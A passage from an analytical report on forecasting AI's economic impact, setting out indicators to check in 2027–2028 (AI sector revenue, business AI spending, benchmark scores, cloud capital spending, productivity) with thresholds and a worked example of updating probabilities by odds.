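It is hard to avoid reading one year as a trend, because ignoring the latest year can be just as wrong. In December 2025, Lifland's median for an automated coder was 2032, and by November 2026 he expected an even more capable system in 2027. Much of his latest revision rests on METR's estimate that the pace had doubled, but METR says the multiple could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3. Todd, however, says his early 2025 forecasts were too low because he put them halfway between the old trend and the faster one that began in 2024, and the faster one continued. The best protection against both errors is to give each trend some weight and decide in advance which new figures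 would change those weights.

### What to watch in 2027 and 2028

Sarma and colleagues recommend fixing such triggers in advance and tying them to things anyone can observe. The values below come from calculations in earlier sections, and each indicator is mainly evidence about one input.

| Indicator and latest value | When to check | Raises the estimate | Lowers the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
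| Run rate of the AI sector outside China, by an unchanged definition: $345 billion | October 2027 | Above $1 trillion | Below $600 billion |
| AI spending at the median US business on Ramp: $16 per employee per month | October 2027 | Above $55 | Below $25 |
| Best score on the Remote Labor Index of freelance projects: 15.8% | End of 2027 | Above 50% | Below 25% |
| Epoch AI's test on its own staff's work: no model met the employee standard | End of 2027 | Most work usable without revision | No change |
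| Capital spending that the five largest US cloud companies plan for 2028: over $1 trillion expected for 2027 | February 2028 | Above $2 trillion | Below $1.2 trillion |
| US labour productivity growth, average of six quarters: 2.1% over the past year | September 2028 | Above 3.5% | Below 2.5% |

The first two rows test demand for present products. Sector revenue of $600 billion in October 2027 would mean 74% growth, the minimum yearly pace needed to reach $2 trillion. Revenue of $1 trillion would mean it had nearly tripled. The typical business would have to spend about $55 per employee to be on course to match what today's top tenth spend by the end of 2029. The next two rows test whether transformative capability is close. Sarma and colleagues suggest two more triggers for this: AI that completes multiweek software projects on its own and AI that automates more than half of AI research.

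Capital spending is a measure of computing supply, the input that matters most for reaching $2 trillion. Early 2028 is nearly the last time that computing capacity could be ordered and still be running by the deadline. Even the slower building path would cost about $1.8 trillion in 2028. Productivity is relevant only to the output threshold, and six quarters of data can reveal only a large rise.

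To update an estimate, a forecaster asks how much more likely an observation would be if the forecast were right than if it were wrong. Suppose sector revenue above $1 trillion in October 2027 is three times as likely in futures where present products go on to create $2 trillion of demand as in futures where they don't. The 30% chance of that demand is odds of 30 to 70. Seeing such revenue would triple the odds to 90 to 70, a 56% chance, and raise the chance of passing $2 trillion from 19% to 30% if the other estimates stayed the same. Suppose instead that revenue is below $600 billion, and that this is a third as likely in futures with that demand as in futures without it. The 30% would then fall to about 13%, and the chance of passing $2 trillion would fall to 12%.
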